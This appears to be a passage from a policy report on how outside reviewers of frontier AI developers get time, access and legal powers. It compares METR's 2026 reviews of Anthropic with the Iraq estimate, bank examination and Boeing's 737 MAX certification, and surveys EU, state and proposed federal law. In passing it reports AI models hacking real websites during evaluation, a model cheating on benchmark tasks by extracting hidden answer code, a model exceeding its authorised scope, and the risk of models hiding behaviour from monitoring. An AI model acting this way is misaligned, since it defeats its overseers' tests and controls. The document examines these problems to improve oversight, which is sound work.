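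Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 nevertheless cites outside testing as consistent with its conclusions about the model's research abilities. That may be accurate, but a hurried reader could mistake this for the check that METR said it had not done.

Few developers or testers publish comparable figures. In its June summary of an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed the model versions it had received but did not say how long it had them. The British and American government institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024 and called their findings preliminary, citing limited time and resources. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with a forthcoming model, whereas one GPT-4 tester had had six months. That report is too old to describe practice in late 2026. Reviewers could make comparison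 much easier by publishing the dates their access began and ended.

Rare behaviour is the hardest kind to find in a short review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs. A reviewer who repeated the same conditions 1,000 times would have had roughly a 2% chance of seeing one, and would have needed about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance. These figures are only a guide, because they assume that every run was equally risky, which is unlikely. Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed its records after events at OpenAI.

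More days would help with this, but some questions also need a different kind of access. In the GPT-5.6 Sol summary, METR worried that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitoring. It wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to internal systems. Tests are also becoming less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Reviewers will probably need more time for each review, even as releases come closer together.

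### How old the findings were in autumn 2026

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The report described the situation as of 15 July. METR published a review of it on 20 October. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low. On 5 November METR published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the start and end dates of METR's work on that study.

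| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | The position that the risk report describes | 0 |
| 12 August | METR begins work on the longer study | 28 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the risk report | 30 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 48 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 | 69 |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the risk report | 97 |
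| 29 October | METR finishes work on the longer study | 106 |
| 5 November | METR publishes the longer study | 113 |

Team B's 105 days fall between METR's 97 and 113, so METR wasn't unusually slow. Its subject simply changed much faster. On 23 September, Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* listed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as still to come. Sonnet 5.5 arrived before the end of that month, and Anthropic had published a system card for Haiku 5.5 by the time METR's longer study appeared. Opus 5 probably belongs on the list too, since the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of reasoning, was publishing scores for it by 24 July. Inside the company, two unreleased models called Model 3 and Model 4 finished training between August and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

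The order of events matters most for Opus 5.5. In its system card, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour to be low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". Anthropic was relying in September on a report about July, and METR's review of it was still 28 days away. METR later agreed about the level of risk, but if it had disagreed, customers would already have been using the new model for those 28 days.

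Of the 113 days before the longer study appeared, 28 passed before METR started, the work took 78 and publication took 7, so publishing faster would save little time. But the study's evidence was much more recent than the 113 days suggest, because METR collected new data from Anthropic, including results from unreleased models, instead of only checking what the company had written about July. A reviewer who can gather current evidence may have more recent information than the safety plan contains.

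Narrower reviews can be faster. METR (2026) took 29 days to publish its review of Anthropic's 11 February report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had sent it a revised version, dated 3 March, and METR reviewed both. Its review of one section of Anthropic's broader February risk report took longer and was published on 8 May, about ten weeks after the report (METR, 2026).

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months. A review that takes 113 days, or almost four months, may therefore appear when the next report is due. A delay of that length also matters more if Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, because they would change about as much in 113 days as they used to in 226.

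### The three-week estimate on Iraq

Government analysts have worked to tighter deadlines than METR's. In the second week of September 2002, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, because Congress was about to decide whether to authorise a war. The intelligence agencies approved the estimate on 1 October, less than three weeks after drafting began, and Congress voted about ten days later. Officials at the National Intelligence Council, which manages the drafting of such estimates, later told the committee that they typically took three to six months and that 60 days would have been very fast.

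The estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

In its July 2004 report, the Senate committee blamed one mistake partly on the speed of drafting. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought that claims about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were highly dubious, but the drafters accidentally put this dissent in the section on aluminium tubes, some 60 pages from the passage on uranium. A member of Congress who read only the uranium passage would not have known that anyone disagreed.

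The drafters also did not send the estimate to a panel of outside experts. A council official told the committee that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", since nobody had a different view. This was a poor excuse, because analysts in the State and Energy Departments had disputed parts of the nuclear case.

The committee found that most of the major judgements overstated the evidence or lacked support in it, and it blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The presidential commission that reported in 2005 also thought analysts had been too attached to their assumptions. Those assumptions were years old, and two more months with the same people might not have changed them. Neither body treated haste as the main cause of the failure, but haste seems to have weakened the checks, including where dissents were placed and perhaps the use of outside readers.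 Rushing the review of a safety plan is likely to weaken its checks in the same way. The reviewers may finish their main tests but have no time to follow up an odd result or dispute how the company describes their work.

### Who can move a release date

Congress set the deadline for the 2002 estimate and could have postponed its vote, although the White House was pressing it to hold one. The agencies writing the estimate could not move the date and earned no revenue by meeting it. An AI company makes money by meeting its release date, but it sets that date itself and can change it without anyone's permission. So when the company tells a reviewer that there is no time, the shortage is at least partly its own choice.

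Its competitors can gain ground while it delays a release for further review. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. Less than three weeks after that, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on one test of computer work against Astra's 57.9%, according to Business Today. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that Opus 5.5 also cost less to use than Anthropic's previous flagships. An extra four-week review would have delayed Opus 5.5 by longer than Astra had been available.

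Delaying a release can also reduce safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse, and as better than Opus 5 at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. If so, each week of review would have left customers on a less safe model. This argument deserves more attention than it usually gets from people who want longer reviews, but it depends on the company's own tests being right, which the reviewer is there to check. The evidence was also mixed, since the system card reports that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests at the lowest rate of the models tested.

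Companies sometimes give up a release date. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI had already said publicly that AI progress needed pacing, and its agents had caused several public incidents, so another failure would have been especially embarrassing. It also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Even so, the decision is good evidence that a release date can move when a company believes its own test results. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have moved the date for an outside reviewer, because the reported reason came from its own tests.

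A share offering is harder to postpone, since it involves banks, investors and employees who may have waited years to sell. A damaging finding before the offering could lower the share price, which gives the company a reason to want the finding delayed until afterward. But American securities law can make a company liable if its prospectus leaves out something important to investors, so its lawyers may prefer to get a serious finding early and disclose it.

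Anthropic's case doesn't show which effect is stronger. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company invited METR in while preparing for its stock market debut. METR's longer study came out two weeks before the shares began trading, so investors could read it in time. But the finding that Anthropic's research was speeding up may have pleased as many investors as it worried, so it is a poor test of whether a listing suppresses bad news.

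No public evidence ties Anthropic's redactions in the study to the offering. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, but did not promise that the analysis would arrive before trading began. When a review falls close to a listing, the commissioner should require the company to reply before investors have to commit their money.

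### When to start a review

Reviewing each model before its release is valuable because someone can still stop the release, but it covers only the models that a company releases. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for use inside the company, so a rule requiring review before release would not have covered it. Yet staff may give such a model access to valuable code, computing power and training runs that few customers could offer, and they can use it to build its successor. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that as each generation arrives faster, there is less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

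The review should start when a model goes into wide internal use, whether or not the company plans to sell it. Companies train many versions and discard most of them, so the rule should apply only when a model beats the last reviewed one by an agreed margin, or when staff outside the team that built it can use it.

A periodic review of the whole company also covers internal models. METR (2025) planned to assess each company rather than concentrate on a single model, and its work has moved in that direction. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluations of particular models in 2025, and only two in 2026 alongside two broader exercises. The first of those exercises, the spring pilot at four developers, included their internal models.

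Periodic reviews tend to be late, and companies don't hold releases for them. That first exercise covered the period up to 16 March, and METR published the results on 19 May, 64 days later. Someone also has to request each review. The trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors had the authority to request an outside review of the August risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

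Standing embedded reviewers can start sooner because they already have access and know the systems. McCandlish said that Anthropic and METR began the process behind the longer study "earlier in the year", while METR's work on the data began in August. A reviewer already inside could have started on Model 3 the day it finished training. Long access also gives reviewers time to revise their views. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times during its eleven weeks there. If METR had stopped after ten days, it would have reported whichever view it held then.

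Embedded reviewers may grow too comfortable with their hosts. OpenAI's first ones are also staying for only weeks or months, too short a time to cover the company continuously.

An incident can also start a review. METR published its inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face on 26 August, about six weeks after the event (METR, *Featured Research*). Such a review has a definite subject, and the company is under public pressure to cooperate, but the review comes after the harm. A review triggered by a capability can come before the harm, but somebody has to measure the capability, and if only the company does so, it also decides whether the review happens.

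For one of the largest developers, a commissioner should combine these designs. Embedded reviewers would start examining a strong new model when it enters wide internal use, and an incident would trigger a separate inquiry within days. The company would get a full review perhaps twice a year. The check before each release could then be short, because it would only need to cover changes since the last full review.

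METR has done something like this before. It had concluded that small further steps from OpenAI's GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain dangers, so it could review GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by asking whether the new model was such a step. METR judged that it was, and found no change in the model's architecture, its training incentives or the means available to it that mattered for those risks. Anthropic tried a similar approach in a 2025 report on sabotage, which METR (2025) reviewed, arguing that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope.

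This saves a lot of time, but several small changes can add up to a large one. Reviewers should therefore measure the change from the last model they fully reviewed, not from the last one released. The earlier conclusion should also expire after a fixed period. Six months seems about right at the current pace, but may soon be too long.

### What to write when time was too short

A reviewer who ran out of time should say so in the first paragraph of the review and list the dates of access, the exact model version and the planned tests they dropped. They should then state which conclusions the completed tests can support.

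METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of how to report an unreliable result. METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said that it considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research, and explained that it based this conclusion on the general trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied.

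Readers tend to take "we found no evidence" to mean that there was nothing to find, so after a short review it is better to say how much the reviewer could have missed. Suppose a reviewer ran 400 tests in ten days and never saw the model try to switch off its monitoring. The report could explain that the tests would almost certainly have caught a model that tried this once in a hundred runs, but would probably have missed one that tried it once in ten thousand. It should add that a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

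If the missing work could affect the release decision, the reviewer should write that the evidence does not yet support releasing the model, and estimate how many more days the work would take. The company can then decide whether to wait, and readers will know that it had the choice. The contract should bar the company from citing the review to support any claim the reviewer did not test. It should also let the reviewer see the relevant passage of the system card before publication.

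## Giving reviewers legal powers

A contract can set out how reviewers get access, what they read and when they publish. But only a company that wants a review will sign one, and it may want the review less after a bad report. If reviewers' powers and protections are set by law, the company cannot withdraw them. Few of the rules that now apply to AI companies give reviewers such powers and protections.

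### From a President's permission to a duty in law

Team B had no basis in law either, since it rested on an agreement between officials that their successors were free to drop. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken estimate on Iraq, Congress instead legislated. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies, and three of its sections deal with challenging the agencies' analysis.

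Section 1017 requires the Director to set up a process for alternative (red-team) analysis and put a person or office in charge of it. Under section 1019, someone must check finished intelligence products for objectivity, independence from politics and sound method. That person may not help produce them, and Congress gets a yearly report. Section 1020 requires the Director to name a person in the Director's office who can hear analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure and open inquiries. Officials call this person the analytic ombudsman.

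These duties outlast any one President or Director. But the agencies need to conduct alternative analysis only "as appropriate", the ombudsman works for the Director, and the three sections set no penalties. The sections mostly make someone responsible for reviewing analysis and let congressional committees ask why if no review takes place.

That has had some effect. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then the ombudsman, reported to the Senate intelligence committee on how the agencies had analysed foreign interference in the 2020 election. He criticised analysts for being reluctant to publish judgements on China that might support policies they disliked, and senior officials for how they had presented the intelligence on Russia. He was willing to criticise people above him, but his report came two months after the election.

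The three sections do not protect analysts from dismissal when their analysis is unwelcome. In May 2025 the Director, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the two heads of the National Intelligence Council weeks after the council contradicted the administration's claims about Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics thought she was punishing them for an inconvenient judgement. In either case, the duty of objectivity did not keep them in their jobs.

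### Six parts of legal standing

A law can give a reviewer six things, and a contract can imitate each of them to some extent.

| Part | What a law can give | What a contract can imitate | If the company changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A right to come in, even uninvited | Passes and desks for a fixed term | It cancels the passes |
| Documents and testimony | Power to demand records and question staff, with penalties for lying | A list of records and private interviews | Staff stop talking, and misleading a private reviewer is usually no crime |
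| Protection from dismissal and lawsuits | Removal only for cause, and immunity for honest reports | A fixed term and a promise not to sue | It waits for the term to end, or sues anyway and relies on the legal costs |
| Lawful handling of secrets | A right to read secrets and pass them to an authority, with criminal penalties for leaks | Confidentiality terms and a sealed copy | It shares less, and a reviewer who passes on a secret risks a lawsuit |
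| A duty to reply | A deadline that a regulator can enforce | A promised reply by a certain date | It misses the date, and the reviewer can publish that fact |
| A consequence for failure | A fine, or an order to stop using a model | An agreed payment, or a signed statement from an executive | It pays and carries on |

The fourth column looks discouraging because of how courts handle broken contracts. Suppose a company cancels METR's passes six months early. Damages normally cover the suing party's losses, and METR, which takes no fee, has lost little money. People harmed by a dangerous model could lose far more, but they did not sign the contract. A judge could order the company to let METR back in, but American courts rarely force two organisations to keep working together. The parties can agree on a fixed sum in advance, but courts won't enforce one that looks like a punishment rather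 than an estimate of the loss.

Of the legal powers a reviewer could have, a contract can best imitate the one that obliges the company to reply, because anyone can see when a deadline is missed. A contract is least effective as a substitute for a legal right of entry, since a reviewer without access soon has nothing new to report.

### The European and state laws

The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest powers now in force. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine under Article 101 of up to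 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. But the powers belong to the Commission, and an outside reviewer can use them only if the Commission appoints that reviewer as an expert under Article 92. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions entering offices or questioning staff, both of which the Commission can do in cartel investigations.

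Other outside reviewers will mostly depend on the EU's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the act. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the rules as they stood in September 2025, says that Measure 7.4 asks companies to include any available results from independent evaluators in their report on a model, or to explain why there are none. Appendix 3.5 covers the evaluators' qualifications, access and freedom from interference. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all signed the code by that September. But signatories still choose their own evaluators, and those evaluators still get their access by contract.

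Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and treats cancelling a contract early as a possible form of retaliation. An evaluator in Europe who reported a breach through the proper channels might therefore have some protection from dismissal. It is much less clear whether an evaluator in San Francisco would.

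California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. Each company still writes its own framework, but breaking it is now against the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger, but this protection does not cover outside reviewers, because they are not employees.

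The law does not require an outside review. *AI Audits* reports that on 2 September 2025 legislators removed from the bill a yearly independent audit that was due to begin in 2030. New York's legislators had dropped a similar requirement from their RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The memo notes that these changes made the laws easier to implement and less risky for trade secrets, but left the developer's own documents as the main assurance.

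SB 53 may still help reviewers indirectly. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official solely to report a suspected breach of the law. A reviewer who finds that a large developer has broken its published framework, which SB 53 prohibits, may therefore be able to show California's attorney general the evidence, even if it contains trade secrets. The reviewer should take legal advice first, because the 2016 act does not clearly prevent the company from suing for breach of contract.

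Illinois went further than the other two states. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, its SB 315 differs from their laws mainly in requiring independent third-party audits. The legislature had passed the bill by early June 2026, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* counts Illinois among the states that have enacted safeguards. An audit requirement deals with companies that would refuse any review, but anyone relying on SB 315 should check who picks the auditor and when the first audit is due.

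In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. CNBC describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are reviewers licensed by the government, and AB 1405 as a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. The version of SB 813 introduced in 2025 let developers decide whether to seek certification. Under that version, licensing would help a company choose a competent reviewer but wouldn't require any company to have one.

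### What Congress has in front of it

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the most detailed federal proposal on 23 July. In September the bill was pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the review would include models that the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

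The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it was doing about each recommendation, and the IVO would have seven days to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the IVO's opinion and a summary of the findings to the department. Missing a deadline or refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

The IVO would also apply a legal test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company could not change that test by rewriting its policy, but two honest reviewers could easily disagree about how to weigh cures for disease against a small chance of disaster.

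The bill does more to equip reviewers than to protect them. The developer chooses and pays the IVO, and nothing in the bill stops the developer from replacing a strict one. The IVO is immune from claims over losses when a catastrophic risk materialises, but this immunity would not clearly cover a lawsuit by the developer over a harsh report about a danger that never materialised. A candid reviewer probably has more reason to fear the developer's lawsuit. The bill also gives employees who talk to the IVO no protection from retaliation.

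The licence does give the IVO a reason to be candid. The department must revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. An IVO that softened a report could therefore lose its whole business, which may matter more to it than keeping one client.

The developer must describe how it will respond to a recommendation, but the bill itself does not require the developer to follow it. The stronger power is the emergency order, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison.

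In October 2026 Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft of its own AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the draft protects whistleblowers.

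Some coverage stressed the draft's high threshold for blocking a model, which is more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers. The bigger difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first, while Anthropic's draft requires a judge's order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports a third proposal, drafted by senators from both parties.

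The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has a wider reach but no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers as internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

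| Part | EU AI Act | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | These powers in force since August 2026 | SB 53 in force. RAISE starts in January 2027. SB 315, SB 813 and AB 1405 enacted in 2026 | Proposed | Proposed | Voluntary |
| Entry | The AI Office or appointed experts can test a model | Illinois requires audits. SB 53 and RAISE do not | A licensed reviewer, all year round | Periodic review by a registered evaluator | The company invites an auditor |
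| Documents and testimony | Documents and source code | No right for reviewers in SB 53 or RAISE | Unredacted records and access to staff, but not under oath | No details public | None |
| Protection from dismissal and lawsuits | The company cannot dismiss the Commission's experts | SB 53 covers some employees, not reviewers | Partial immunity, but no bar on dismissal | Pay cannot depend on the result | None |
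| Handling of secrets | Officials and experts must protect them | Developers may redact what they publish | The reviewer reads them, and the department can rule on redactions | No details public | None |
| Duty to reply | To the Commission's requests | None to a reviewer under SB 53 or RAISE | Within 14 days | No details public | A board committee should see that problems are fixed |
| Consequence | Fines, and limits on a model | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 | Daily fines, and suspension in an emergency | A judge can suspend a model | None |

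Only the EU column combines several of these powers in a law already in force, and there they belong mainly to officials.

### How bank examiners get their powers

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but bank examiners get their powers from statute.

Federal law lets examiners of national banks examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. The bank pays for examinations through fees to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but the regulator picks the examiners and the bank cannot dismiss them. After leaving government, senior examiners must generally wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. If the examiners find something dangerous, the regulator can order the bank to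 stop, fine it or remove its executives. By contrast, Anthropic granted METR's access and can end it.

Supervisors with full examination powers can still fail through timidity. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings. The Federal Reserve's own review the next month found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Some lenders also changed regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, and many people believed it wanted a gentler supervisor. Congress later abolished that office. A law that lets AI companies choose among competing licensed reviewers encourages them to look for a gentler one too.

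Amodei seems to accept that voluntary access isn't enough. In his September essay, he called on governments to require other leading companies to match Anthropic's commitment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five elements that legislation should contain. If Congress adopts that idea, the evaluators should report to a public authority that can order changes, because otherwise they would have an examiner's access without an examiner's powers.

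### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Amodei has also pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model. In June 2026 he argued that AI models, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release, The Decoder reports in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The FAA has most of the six parts of legal standing. It can enter factories, demand data, fine manufacturers, ground fleets and refuse to certify aircraft. It had these powers when two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

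In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, and the pilots' manual did not describe it.

Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. American law allows the agency to delegate certification work to a manufacturer, whose staff act as the agency's representatives while the manufacturer pays their salaries. These people had legal authority, full access and deep expertise, but their careers depended on Boeing.

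An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked. The agency had received information about it in fragments, and the panel saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. In September 2020, the House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. FAA representatives at Boeing knew of the result but did not tell the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who answered perceived potential undue pressure. It found that in other cases FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

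Another official inquiry, by a committee that the Transportation Department appointed, was less critical. It reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was a sound part of it. American airlines' safety record gives that view some support, since they went almost sixteen years from February 2009 without a major fatal crash. The FAA also could not easily have done all the certification work itself. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that this would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

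Still, the inquiries that examined MCAS most closely found that the regulator did not understand a safety-critical system. A power to demand documents is of little use to an agency that doesn't know which ones to ask for, and the company employed the people best placed to advise the agency.

Congress tightened the arrangement in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual representatives, and supervisors who interfere with them risk penalties. But in February 2024 an expert panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, notably in decisions about pay.

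An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's representatives, because its staff would not work for the developer. But the developer would still choose and pay it, so some of the same pressure would remain. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department order extra assessments to check an IVO's work, but the department would need enough experts of its own to recognise a weak report and know when to use this power. Those experts should also sometimes repeat an IVO's tests.

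### Objections to compulsory review

The hardest practical objection to answer is the shortage of qualified reviewers. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A compulsory system might produce a rush of weak audits that reassure people without finding much.

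The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Companies would not have to retain an IVO until the department had licensed one with capacity to take the work, and an IVO could hire specialists for parts of it. Demand may also attract people. CNBC reports that Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year. But gaining experience inside a frontier company takes longer than raising money. Compulsory review should therefore start with the few largest developers, as the bill does, and expand only as the pool of reviewers grows.

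Opponents also argue that law moves too slowly for AI. Amodei himself said that "passing laws can take time" and wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. King replies in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill licenses organisations to judge a developer's safeguards instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which helped draft the bill, adds that competing IVOs can improve their methods and that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO whose work fails.

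That is a good answer to the worry about obsolete rules, but not to the worry about delay. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Even if it licensed a capable IVO the day it finished them, the largest developers would have another year to retain one, and the first report could take six months more. The first report could therefore come about two years after the bill became law, so legislation is no substitute for good contracts now.

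A government could also use legal powers for political ends, stopping the products of a company it dislikes on the pretext of safety or going easy on one it favours. Anthropic has reason to worry, since the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June export controls halted access to two of its models for almost three weeks. The government may have had sound reasons, but a company in that position would want a judge involved. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation made a related complaint about an earlier Senate bill that would have required federal approval before release. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes him calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

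The FRONTIER Act does not require approval before every release. An emergency order would need written reasons, Congress would receive a copy within three days, and courts could review the final order. The bill also bars the President and other officials from using any other means to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary of Commerce appoints the official who grants and revokes IVO licences, so an administration could still put pressure on the reviewers. A fixed term for that official, with removal only for cause, would help if the courts allowed it.

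Leaving everything to the executive does not avoid politics either. President Biden's order on AI placed some duties on developers. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, then created a voluntary review of new models in June 2026. When rules change this easily, companies cannot plan around them and reviewers cannot rely on them.

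The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the industry group NetChoice as warning that an "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Delay and leaks could cost companies much more than review fees. A company that only just qualified for the FRONTIER Act's top tier would have spent about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even a $50 million yearly review would add about 1.5%. The bill lets companies impose narrow security rules on the IVO and exempts reports in the government's hands from freedom-of-information requests. These protections should reduce the risk of leaks but can't remove it, because more people would hold the secrets.

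The last dispute is over who makes the rules. Companies complain that differing state laws force them to prepare the same evidence in several forms. *AI Audits* suggests that one well-organised file, based on the EU's model report, could have satisfied both the code of practice and the audit bills then before Illinois and Michigan, so the burden may be smaller than companies claim. Congress has also hesitated to block state laws. Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

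Both federal proposals would nevertheless override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of laws the FRONTIER Act's clause targets. A single strong national rule would be better than several weak ones, and state attorneys general could still help enforce it. But the clause has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers would not have to publish a federal safety framework or undergo the bill's yearly compliance audit for another year, and the IVO's review would come later still. In the meantime, states could lose the power to enforce existing rules. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state rule lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

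## A worked case: METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research

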